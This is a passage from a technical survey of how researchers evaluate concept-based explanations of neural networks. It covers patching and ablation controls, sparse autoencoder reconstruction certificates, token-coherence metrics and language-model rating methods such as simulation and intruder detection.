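Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects correct directions. Their example is a small network with hidden values (x, 0, x), whose output, twice the second value plus the third, equals x. The third value therefore carries the signal. Patching that value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along only the component of its direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output to just 1.8.

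That result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for unit vectors, and after rescaling to unit length, the readable part gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse, which is incorrect for this network. Their conclusion about the test still holds, because neither version of the test identifies the correct direction here. After rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives the full 5. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the correct direction.

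Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patches in its MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model answers 91.6% of the prompts correctly. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the change in the difference between two logits. Wu and colleagues think a 4% rate means the search found nothing. If it had found something, they would call the result a fact about the network rather than an illusion.

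Much of this dispute is about the word "illusion". Both sides accept that patching can change the output through a direction with a disconnected part. This is a problem for a faithfulness score, because the patch only shows what the model would compute if someone moved that direction. The risk is greatest when researchers train a direction to have a large effect and then cite that effect as evidence. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP layer. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up when they traced how the model used it.

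### Effects that come from size alone

A large enough edit in almost any direction changes the output. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so a concept with twice the activation can score four times as high under ABL-Div without being any more relevant to the model.

In the toy model from the previous section, ablating the linear concept moved h a distance of 2 and gave a KL divergence of 0.11. Two steps of the same length at right angles to v give 0.47 and 0.81, even though they leave the concept's activation unchanged. These effects are several times larger, so the score of 0.11 is not good evidence that the concept matters.

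Every ablation score needs controls, which are edits of the same length, at the same token, in other directions. A researcher can then report what share of the controls have a smaller effect than ablating the concept. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction probably has little to do with anything the model uses, so it is an easy control to beat. Other features active on the same token, like the ones Liu and Deng used for comparison, are harder to beat.

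Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, used a related control for a whole SAE. They randomly reassigned the activation values to different features, using the same reshuffling throughout. This kept the number of active features and their activation values the same, but the error in the model's loss rose substantially in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, so sparsity and activation values alone do not explain the SAE's performance. This is not quite a matched-size control, because adding different decoder directions can still change the length of the rebuilt vector.

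### Effects and labels

A direction can pass all these checks and still have the wrong label. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that reshuffling might disrupt an SAE just as much if nobody could interpret its features. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the MLP layers that lower the top token's logit may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's intermediate results.

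Ablating a feature labelled "France" might make "Paris" less likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in", but the same result would be expected if the feature represented capital cities or famous landmarks. Prompts for which the labels imply different results are more useful. After "The Colosseum is in", ablation should make "Rome" less likely if the feature represents capital cities or famous landmarks, but not if it represents France. After "The French flag is blue, white and", ablation should change the output only if the feature represents France. Researchers should write down these predictions before running the ablation, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits the result afterwards. They should also measure the logits of the tokens in question, not just KL divergence.

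### Running the model on the reconstruction

Ablating concepts one at a time does not show whether a set of concepts captures everything the model needs. To test the whole set, researchers replace h with the vector rebuilt from the concepts and let the remaining layers run as usual. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal turn this test into a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's expected loss that holds with high probability:

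original loss ≤ loss on the reconstruction + average change in loss + Δη + sampling margin

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first run the SAE on a separate calibration text and collect every feature that appears. The first term on the right is the model's loss when the reconstruction is restricted to these features. The second is the average absolute difference between the original loss and the loss on the SAE's unrestricted reconstruction. η is the share of test sequences that need a feature outside the collection, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The margin accounts for the finite number of test sequences. If the limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, they conclude that the SAE preserves enough information to certify the model.

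For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 test sequences, the four terms are about 6.21, 0.92, 0.05 and 0.75 bits, which add up to a limit of 7.9 bits. Uniform guessing would give 17.0 bits, so the SAE passes easily. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B also pass at the layers tested.

This is a low bar. The original model's loss is 5.3 bits, and one can measure that directly without an SAE, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. Their measurements of how far the outputs differ are more informative:

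| Llama-3-8B layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same top prediction | Loss on the reconstruction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7% | 12.1 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0% | 6.2 |

Even at layer 30, the reconstruction changes the model's top prediction a third of the time. At layers 4 to 16, no amount of test data would bring the certificate below uniform guessing. The early reconstructions are less accurate, and later layers amplify their errors. The differences between layers are much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern may be specific to the Llama model and its SAEs.

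Part of the result also comes from the test itself, which kept only the strongest features on each token (64 in the Llama runs). Some SAEs may have been trained with a different rule, which could have made their reconstructions worse. The limit also depends on the amount of calibration text. For layer 30, it rises from 7.9 to 12.1 bits when the same SAE is calibrated on 0.28 million tokens instead of 2.24 million, mostly because more test sequences need a feature that the calibration text missed. Certificates are therefore comparable only if they use the same amount of calibration text.

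### Whether a person could follow the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), a paper on vision models, that many reported gains in faithfulness are artificial. Their argument concerns the surrogate, the function that turns an explanation back into the model's output. If the surrogate is complicated, the score can be high even when a person who sees the concepts can't tell how they lead to the prediction. One earlier measure rebuilds the hidden representation and runs the original model on it. Another trains a small neural network with about a million parameters to do the rebuilding. Neither uses the importance scores that the explanation gives its concepts, and both evaluate only the predicted or correct class.

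An alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's activation by its stated importance for a class and adds up the results. It then compares these totals with the model's logits for all classes. A second error measure gives the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the distribution computed from these totals to match the model's.

Since nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations and knew in advance how they should rank by faithfulness. The perfect one copied the weights of the model's final layer, the next had random importance scores, and the last had random concepts as well. On an image classifier with 101 object categories, SURF's probability error rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.862 and then 0.883. The measure that runs the original model on the reconstruction still gave a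 perfect score when the importance scores were random. One version of the measure with the trained network matched the model's top prediction 9% of the time for the perfect explanation, but 97.6% of the time for the completely random one.

They then compared seven methods for discovering concepts, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Probability error (lower is better) | Same top prediction |
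|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Four of the seven methods almost always reproduce the top prediction, but their probability errors range from 0.195 to 0.628. Measuring only agreement on the top class would have hidden this difference. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful, though the cutoff for faithfulness is a matter of judgement.

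Kumar and Ahuja also reject deletion scores, the family to which ABL belongs. Setting a concept to a baseline such as zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and may create a representation that the model never produces. These problems are real, but their evidence comes from research on input attribution, and they leave deletion scores out of their own comparison. Their experiment therefore shows only that SURF beats two other surrogate measures, not that it beats a careful ablation. SURF also had an advantage on the perfect explanation, because it has the same form as the final linear layer that the explanation copied.

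SURF works only at that final layer. In the middle of a language model, the remaining computation is far from linear, so a weighted sum of concepts shouldn't be expected to reproduce the output. Researchers have to run the original model on the reconstruction instead, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal do. Kumar and Ahuja criticise this kind of surrogate, and their objection still applies, because the complete set of neurons rebuilds h exactly and would get a perfect score, but nobody could follow an explanation with thousands of active neurons per token. A reconstruction score from a middle layer therefore means little without the number of concepts active on each token.

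## Computing a readability score from the patterns that activate a concept most

One way to compute a readability score comes from topic modelling, where researchers also needed a substitute for human raters. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents and describes each group by its most probable words. Readers can easily see a topic in "judge, jury, verdict, appeal" but not in "judge, salad, copper, Tuesday". *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman et al., 2010) and *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (Mimno et al., 2011) use formulas that score how closely each pair of words on a list is related.

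*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of score as correlating well with human assessments. But Hoyle and colleagues objected in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) that automatic coherence can rank one topic model above another where people see no difference. Both claims can be true, because a formula that separates obvious topics from random lists will correlate with human ratings on a mixed sample, even if small differences in its score mean nothing. Small differences in average coherence between two explanation methods may be meaningless for the same reason.

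Trifonov and colleagues applied the idea to a neural network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then rebuilds the sentence. For each coordinate of the vector, they took the ten sentences with the highest values and averaged the similarity of all pairs. In a network trained on image captions, the top sentences for one coordinate were about people surfing, and that coordinate had the best score of the examples they give. Li and colleagues did much the same for concepts in a language model, using tokens instead of sentences.

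### Collecting the patterns

On the input side, Li and colleagues run the model on a sample of text, compute the activation a(h) for every token and select the tokens where it is highest. Their main tests used 2,560 samples of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code.

A token on its own may not show what the concept responds to, because h also carries information about the preceding text. Li and colleagues therefore remove each word of the context in turn and measure how much the activation changes. Suppose a concept has an activation of 8 on the last word of "The river burst its banks". Removing "river" lowers the activation to 2, so "river" has a contribution of 6. Removing "burst" lowers it to 6, a contribution of 2, and removing "The" or "its" leaves it at 8. A reader who sees "river" next to "banks" on the list can tell that the concept has nothing to do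 with money. Li and colleagues keep the ten tokens with the largest activation or the largest contribution to a highly activated token.

On the output side, they replace h with a vector in which the concept is highly active and other concepts are not. They then run the remaining layers and keep the tokens with the highest probability. In the toy model from the earlier sections, the concept's direction is (3, 4). Replacing h with this vector gives the logits (3, 4, 0), so the second token ranks first, although the model predicted the first token at h = (2, 1). Like ablating to zero, this replacement may give the later layers a vector that does not normally occur, so the concept may promote different tokens in ordinary text.

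The two lists can look very different. For one SAE feature, the input tokens include "north", "west", "eastern" and "dorsal", while the output tokens include "ward", "bound", "most" and "ampton". The output tokens complete words such as "northward", "westbound", "northernmost" and "Southampton", but the list seems random to a reader who doesn't notice this. Li and colleagues score the lists separately and mark the scores with the prefixes IN and OUT.

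### Four measures of similarity

A list's score is the average similarity between all pairs of its tokens. A list of ten tokens has 45 pairs. Li and colleagues compare four definitions of similarity.

UCI and UMass, named after the universities where they originated, come from topic modelling and measure how often two words occur together. In their formulas, P(x) is the share of text samples that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A small constant, ε, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. EmbDist and EmbCos compare embeddings, written e(x), vectors that each represent a token by itself. Li and colleagues mention BERT, a separate language model, as a possible source of embeddings, but their experiments use the embedding matrix of the model they are explaining.

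Suppose that "north", "south" and "piano" each appear in 1% of samples. "North" and "south" appear together in 0.002% of samples, while "north" and "piano" appear together in 0.01%, exactly as often as chance would predict. Their embeddings are (3, 4) for "north", (4, 3) for "south" and (4, −3) for "piano". Leaving out ε, the four measures give these values:

| Measure | Similarity of x and y | "north" and "south" | "north" and "piano" |
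|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | ln [(P(x, y) + ε) / (P(x)P(y))] | ln 0.2 = −1.6 | ln 1 = 0 |
| UMass | ln [(P(x, y) + ε) / P(y)] | ln 0.002 = −6.2 | ln 0.01 = −4.6 |
| EmbDist | Minus the distance between e(x) and e(y) | −1.4 | −7.1 |
| EmbCos | Cosine of the angle between e(x) and e(y) | 0.96 | 0 |

Higher values mean greater similarity in every row. "North" is closer to "south" than to "piano" by the embedding measures, but closer to "piano" by the co-occurrence measures. UCI compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance, so a negative value means that they appear together less often than chance predicts. This can easily happen with words that have related meanings, because a writer often needs only one of them.

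Another problem with UMass is that its score depends on how common the words are and on their order. If "dorsal" appears in 0.01% of samples and is unrelated to "north", the score is −4.6 when "dorsal" is y and −9.2 when "north" is y.

Both co-occurrence measures also need a lot of text. In a corpus of 2,560 samples, "north" would appear in about 26. An equally common but unrelated word would appear in the same sample as "north" only 0.26 times on average, so most such pairs would never appear together, and their score would depend entirely on ε. Such a pair has a UCI of −4.6 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and −18.4 with ε = 10⁻¹². Li and colleagues use UCI and UMass only for input tokens, since a token that a concept promotes may not appear in the text at all.

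EmbDist avoids these problems, but it depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their direction. If "North" with a capital letter had the embedding (6, 8), it would point in the same direction as "north". EmbCos would be 1 because it ignores length, but EmbDist would be −5, much worse than for "north" and "south". EmbCos agreed with Li and colleagues' human raters better than EmbDist did.

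The example with "north" and "south" is based on a real case. Li and colleagues scored 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model. IN-EmbCos ranked a feature for compass directions first of the 200 concepts, while IN-UCI ranked it 172nd. Li and colleagues explain that a text sample may name only one direction, so the words rarely occur together.

One case is not enough to judge which measure is better overall, but this explanation would apply to any concept whose tokens are alternatives to one another, such as units of length. UCI still has an advantage for words that belong together but differ in meaning, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower".

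Averaging over pairs can also hide the fact that a concept is polysemantic, whatever the measure. Suppose five tokens are about cooking and five are about law, with a cosine of 0.9 within each group and 0 between the groups. Only 20 of the 45 pairs lie within a group, so EmbCos is 0.4. Ten tokens on one vague theme, with a cosine of 0.4 for every pair, would get the same score. Reporting the spread of the pairwise values along with their average would distinguish the two cases.

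### Reading the tokens from the weights

A corpus contains few examples of a rare concept, and running the model on more text takes time. Liu and Deng instead use the weights to find the tokens associated with an SAE feature. To find input tokens, they take the dot product of the feature's encoder direction with each token's embedding. The tokens with the highest values should activate the feature. To find output tokens, they apply the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction and multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its last hidden representation into logits. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest values.

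This method skips all the layers between the feature and the vocabulary, so it can miss a feature that responds to a whole phrase or one that affects the output only through later layers. The method of Li and colleagues includes those layers.

Liu and Deng started with 23 candidate metrics for the token lists and chose three that are only moderately correlated:

- Cosine similarity is the average over the embeddings of the top ten tokens, as in EmbCos.
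- Levenshtein similarity compares spelling. For each pair, it divides the number of single-character edits that turn one token into the other by the length of the longer token, and subtracts the result from 1. "Http" becomes "https" with one edit, which gives 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.
- Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens after a softmax. It is 0 if one token has all the weight and ln 100, about 4.605, if all have the same weight.

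A feature counts as semantic if it passes the cutoff on all three measures. Liu and Deng set the cutoffs at the median values from one layer of each model and apply them to all its other layers. On the input side, the entropy cutoff was between 4.597 and 4.605 in all three models they studied. A feature could pass this cutoff with almost perfectly even scores, even though low entropy is supposed to mean that a few tokens dominate.

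On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend mostly on the cutoffs. For Gemma-2-9B, the share falls from 50% to 10% as the cutoffs move from the 25th to the 75th percentile, but the ranking of layers by pass rate barely changes.

The layer results are a good reason to score both the input and output sides. In Llama, hardly any features pass the output test in the first layers, but more than half do in the last one. Many features pass the input test in the first layers, but very few do after the first third of the model. Scoring only promoted tokens would suggest that the early layers contain almost nothing readable. In the Gemma models, which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the pass rate on both sides is high at the beginning, lower in the middle and high again at the end.

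To check the classification, Liu and Deng gave the top five tokens of each sampled feature to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. For each model and side, they sampled eight layers, and from each layer they took 1,000 features that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. They did not tell the judge which features had passed. They measured agreement between the judge and the tests with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The mean κ was 0.83, which corresponds to agreement on about 92% of features.

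The agreement is high, but the sample leaves out every feature that passed only one or two of the tests, and those are probably the hardest to judge. The judge also saw only tokens, so its answers cannot show whether a person would understand what the feature does in a text.

Liu and Deng's ablations, described earlier, are better evidence that the tokens matter to the model. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This comparison somewhat favours the semantic feature, because the token was chosen to suit it. The gap in KL divergence is fairer evidence, because that measure does not favour any token.

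The size of the edit remains a problem. Liu and Deng matched the decoder directions to within 5% in length, but the edit also grows with the activation. Each semantic feature was at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active at the same position. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so a partner with a tenth of the activation would have about a hundredth of the effect, even if its direction mattered just as much. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the median divergences are 0.023 for semantic features and 0.0002 for their partners, a ratio of roughly 100. Matching activation times decoder length would show how much of the gap comes from the features themselves.

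### What the strongest activations leave out

Coherence scores usually cover only the inputs that activate a concept most, which may not represent the rest of its range, as Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Trifonov and colleagues tested for this by scoring each coordinate twice, once on its ten highest-ranked sentences and once on ten random sentences where it was nonzero.

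They compared several ways of making the sentence vectors sparse. One, k-Sparse, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the others to zero. Another, Sparsemax, turns the vector into a probability distribution in which many entries are exactly zero. The table shows the average coherence of one version of each on film dialogue. The similarity measure is the negative of a distance between the words of two sentences, so values closer to zero are better.

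| | Ten highest-ranked sentences | Ten random active sentences |
|---|---|---|
| k-Sparse (15 values kept) | −1.76 | −1.98 |
| Sparsemax (temperature 20) | −2.02 | −1.89 |

K-Sparse scores better on the top sentences and Sparsemax on the random ones. Random pairs of sentences from the whole dataset score −2.06, so k-Sparse's advantage over chance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.08 once the test goes beyond the top ten. Trifonov and colleagues suggest that a high value under Sparsemax may mean only that a sentence contains few other features, because the values must add up to 1. Sparsemax did badly on both tests with image captions, so its advantage on random sentences is not general. Still, the ranking of methods can depend on which part of the activation range one samples.

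Running the same check on a language model would take little extra work. Researchers could compute IN-EmbCos on the top ten tokens and again on ten random tokens with a positive activation, then report both numbers.

### Similar texts that the feature misses

Even a sample from the whole range of activations contains only texts that activate the concept, so it cannot show how many similar texts fail to activate it. A reader who sees ten harmful requests in the sample will probably assume that harmful requests in general activate the concept, when only some of them may.

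Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether SAE features fire on new texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. They did not give the model a written description of the feature, since a bad description could make a good feature look insensitive.

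They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Most features that seem readable therefore respond to similar texts. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

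A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. Tian and colleagues therefore asked annotators to compare new texts with a feature's original examples, without telling them where the new texts came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the features rather than to the texts.

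The 6% figure applies to common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the examples were shortened. Rare features may well be less sensitive, but this test did not include them.

Sensitivity also falls as SAEs get larger. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific one fires instead, may be the reason. For example, a feature for mathematics might not fire on algebra because another feature covers it. The Arabic feature that failed to fire on "al-" looks similar. Narrower features can have very coherent top tokens, so a comparison based only on coherence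 may favour large SAEs without showing how much each feature misses.

### Grammar and attention

A concept can also be easy to understand without having similar tokens. Trifonov and colleagues found a coordinate whose top ten captions all begin with "there is a". The pattern is easy to see, but the coordinate's score was −3.47, worse than the −3.12 for random pairs of captions. Their method removes very common words before computing similarity, so it deleted the only words the captions shared.

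EmbCos does not require this step, but it can fail in a similar way. For example, a concept that fires on the first word after an opening quotation mark might have ten unrelated tokens on its list. Li and colleagues told their human raters to reward grammatical patterns, such as a concept that often fires on verbs like "is" and "seems", and similarities of form, such as tokens that can all serve as suffixes. EmbCos measures these only as far as the embeddings reflect them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that coherence may not capture everything that makes an explanation readable, and they see it mainly as a way to filter large numbers of concepts.

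Some features may mainly affect the model's internal computation, which a token list would not show. In an attention layer, each position computes a query and compares it with the keys of the positions before it, and the best matches determine where it gets information. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how each SAE feature would affect the queries and keys of the next layer. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one part of that layer, its ten best-matching keys would receive more than 95% of the attention.

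By this definition, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares are rough because the calculation compares every feature with every other feature in the SAE, although only a few are active at once. An ablation test supports the classification. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the next layer's attention more than removing a comparison feature did, although this test has the same problem with unmatched activations.

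In most layers of the Gemma models, features that failed the token tests had stronger links to attention than features that passed. Keeping only concepts with coherent tokens therefore tends to discard the features most involved in moving information between positions. In the early layers of Llama, the opposite can be true.

### Spelling variants and the geometry of embeddings

A coherence score can be too high as well as too low. Language models often have separate tokens for the same word with a capital letter or a leading space, and these duplicates can raise the score. The compass feature's top ten includes "South" twice, with and without a space, as well as "north" and "North", so it has only eight different words. Its score would probably stay high without the duplicates, but the scores of other concepts depend on them more.

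Liu and Deng show a sample of Gemma-2-9B features in which one feature's list consists mainly of variants of "ex", such as "Ex", "EX" and "exc", and has an average cosine similarity of 0.48. A feature for cold, with tokens such as "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", has only 0.42, although most people would probably find it easier to understand. A simple correction is to ignore capitals and spaces, keep one version of each word and fill the gaps with the next tokens in the ranking.

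Whether variants should count depends on the definition of readable. Liu and Deng told their judge to accept different spellings of one word but to reject tokens that merely share a few letters. Li and colleagues told their raters to reward tokens with a similar structure. Unrelated words that all end in "-ness" would therefore be readable by Li and colleagues' standard but not by Liu and Deng's.

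The choice of embedding model can also raise the score. In some models, all embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so even unrelated items have a high cosine similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) studied this problem with images in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. The average cosine similarity between image embeddings was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. When they used each of these models to score the same SAE features, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the SAE came from.

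How close together a model's embeddings lie may also affect comparisons between language models. At the layers where Liu and Deng set their output cutoffs, the median cosine similarity of a feature's top tokens was 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's features may be more coherent, or its embeddings may lie closer together overall.

Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs would remove much of this effect. For images, a CLIP score of 0.60 is only 0.08 above CLIP's average, while a DINOv3 score of 0.30 is 0.23 above DINOv3's. Within a single model, the correction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

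Filus and Pokuciński score each SAE feature without using embeddings. They take pairs of images that activate the feature and compare which features are active on each image. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and features 2, 3 and 4 on the other, the images share two of four features, so their similarity is 0.5. The feature's score is the average similarity over many pairs. With SAEs trained on DINOv3, where embeddings are least distorted, the correlation with the embedding-based score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 setups.

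This score still depends on the SAE, since features that fire often will overlap more by chance. It also does not work for a single TCAV direction, which has no other features to compare it with. Filus and Pokuciński tested it only on images, although the formula could also be used on text.

For promoted tokens, using the model's own embeddings is also somewhat circular. Li and colleagues have a sensible reason to use them, since they want to know whether the model treats the tokens as similar. But when the tokens come straight from the weights, as in Liu and Deng's method, they are listed because their vectors point in a similar direction to the feature. In a model that uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, this alone makes them similar to one another. If two embeddings each have a cosine of 0.6 with the feature's direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other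 is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Even a random direction would therefore score above zero. Scoring the same lists with embeddings from a different model would show how much of the coherence remains.

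## Scoring readability with a language model as the rater

A language model can read whole passages, so it may detect a grammatical pattern or set phrase that EmbCos misses. In the most common approach, one model describes a concept and another tests the description on new text.

### Predicting activations from a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring and applied it to GPT-2. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with each token's activation, and writes a short description of the neuron. Then, given only the description and a set of test passages, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about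 0 if they are unrelated.

EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the description says just "the word 'stop'", the test passages are "please don't stop" and "the bus stop", and each word is one token:

| | please | don't | stop | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
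| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 0.63. It would be 1 on the first passage alone, so a test that used only activating passages would not show that the description is too broad. Bills and colleagues mixed strongly activating passages with random ones, but few random passages contain "stop", so their test could still miss the flaw.

Most descriptions still scored poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8.

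A high correlation also doesn't directly measure the neuron's effect on the output. Bills and colleagues had a causal alternative, ablation scoring, but mostly used correlation because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that proxy. It tested whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that fit its description, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions did badly on both tests.

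### Yes-or-no questions

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the rater reads the description and a passage, then decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the rater sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

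Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. One that captures the topic but not the tokens usually scores better on detection than on fuzzing.

The result also depends on which inactive passages the researcher chooses. The score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the rater's accuracy on active and inactive passages, where chance is 50%. Suppose a rater tests the description "the word 'stop'" and accepts every active passage. The balanced accuracy is 99.5% if one in a hundred inactive passages contains "stop", but 75% if half of them do. A description that is too broad can therefore score well when the inactive passages are random, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

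Human raters judged how well each of 81 descriptions fit a passage, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activation). The rank correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a method that needs less compute, which measures how similar the embedding of the description is to the embeddings of active passages. These figures concern only the quality of descriptions.

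Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found one that promotes words associated with reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. For such features they propose intervention scoring. The model generates text with and without a change to the feature, and a rater model calculates how much more likely the description is given the changed text than the unchanged text. They compare only changes of equal strength, measured by KL divergence, because a strong enough change makes the output repetitive and therefore easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature whose inputs are hard to describe may still have a describable effect on the output.

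### Three things in one score

The main difficulty with all these methods is that the score depends on the concept, the description and the rater at once. In the "stop" example, adding "after 'don't' or 'won't'" to the description would raise the score from 0.63 to 1 without changing the feature.

In practice, scores have risen without the neurons themselves becoming any easier to understand. OpenAI reports that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and again when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples. Human descriptions scored higher still.

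Changing the rater has a similar effect. When Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. Smaller raters also gave lower scores on fuzzing and detection. The choice of examples for the explainer matters too, because descriptions based only on the strongest activations are more specific but miss more of the weaker ones.

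A low score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unreadable. Two explanation methods may get different scores only because the explainer is better at describing one method's concepts.

### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, don't give the rater a description of the feature. In their test, intruder detection, the rater sees five short passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. This intruder activates other features instead. All five passages have highlighted tokens, which are the tokens where the feature fires in the four active passages and random tokens in the intruder.

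To cover more than the strongest activations, Paulo and Belrose divide a feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and take all four active passages from the same group. The feature's score is the rater's accuracy averaged over the groups.

The researchers tested 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and served as the human raters themselves. Their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and rose to 78% for the strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

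Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human raters' scores, although the model was usually less accurate. This correlation is higher than any that Paulo and colleagues found for description-based scores, but the comparison is not quite fair because here the people and the model did the same task. The human raters also knew SAE features well, and other readers might find fewer intruders.

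Scores still depend on the rater when the description is left out. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders, barely more than chance, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.64, compared with 0.84 for Claude. Comparisons of explanation methods should use the same rater, preferably a capable one.

A high score also does not show that a feature has a single meaning. Suppose a feature fires equally often on cooking and law, and the rater picks whichever passage shares its topic with no other. The intruder stands out if the four other passages are split evenly between the topics (probability 3/8) or are all on one topic (1/8). The other half of the time, three are on one topic and one is on the other, so the rater has to guess between that one and the intruder. The expected accuracy is 3/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 75%, well above the average in the experiment. The spread of pairwise similarities,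 suggested earlier for EmbCos, would help identify such features here too.

A rater may be able to find the intruder from the highlighting alone, without understanding the text. If a feature always fires on three tokens in a row, the active passages have three adjacent highlights, while the intruder's are probably scattered. Running the test with the words replaced by blanks would measure how often this works.

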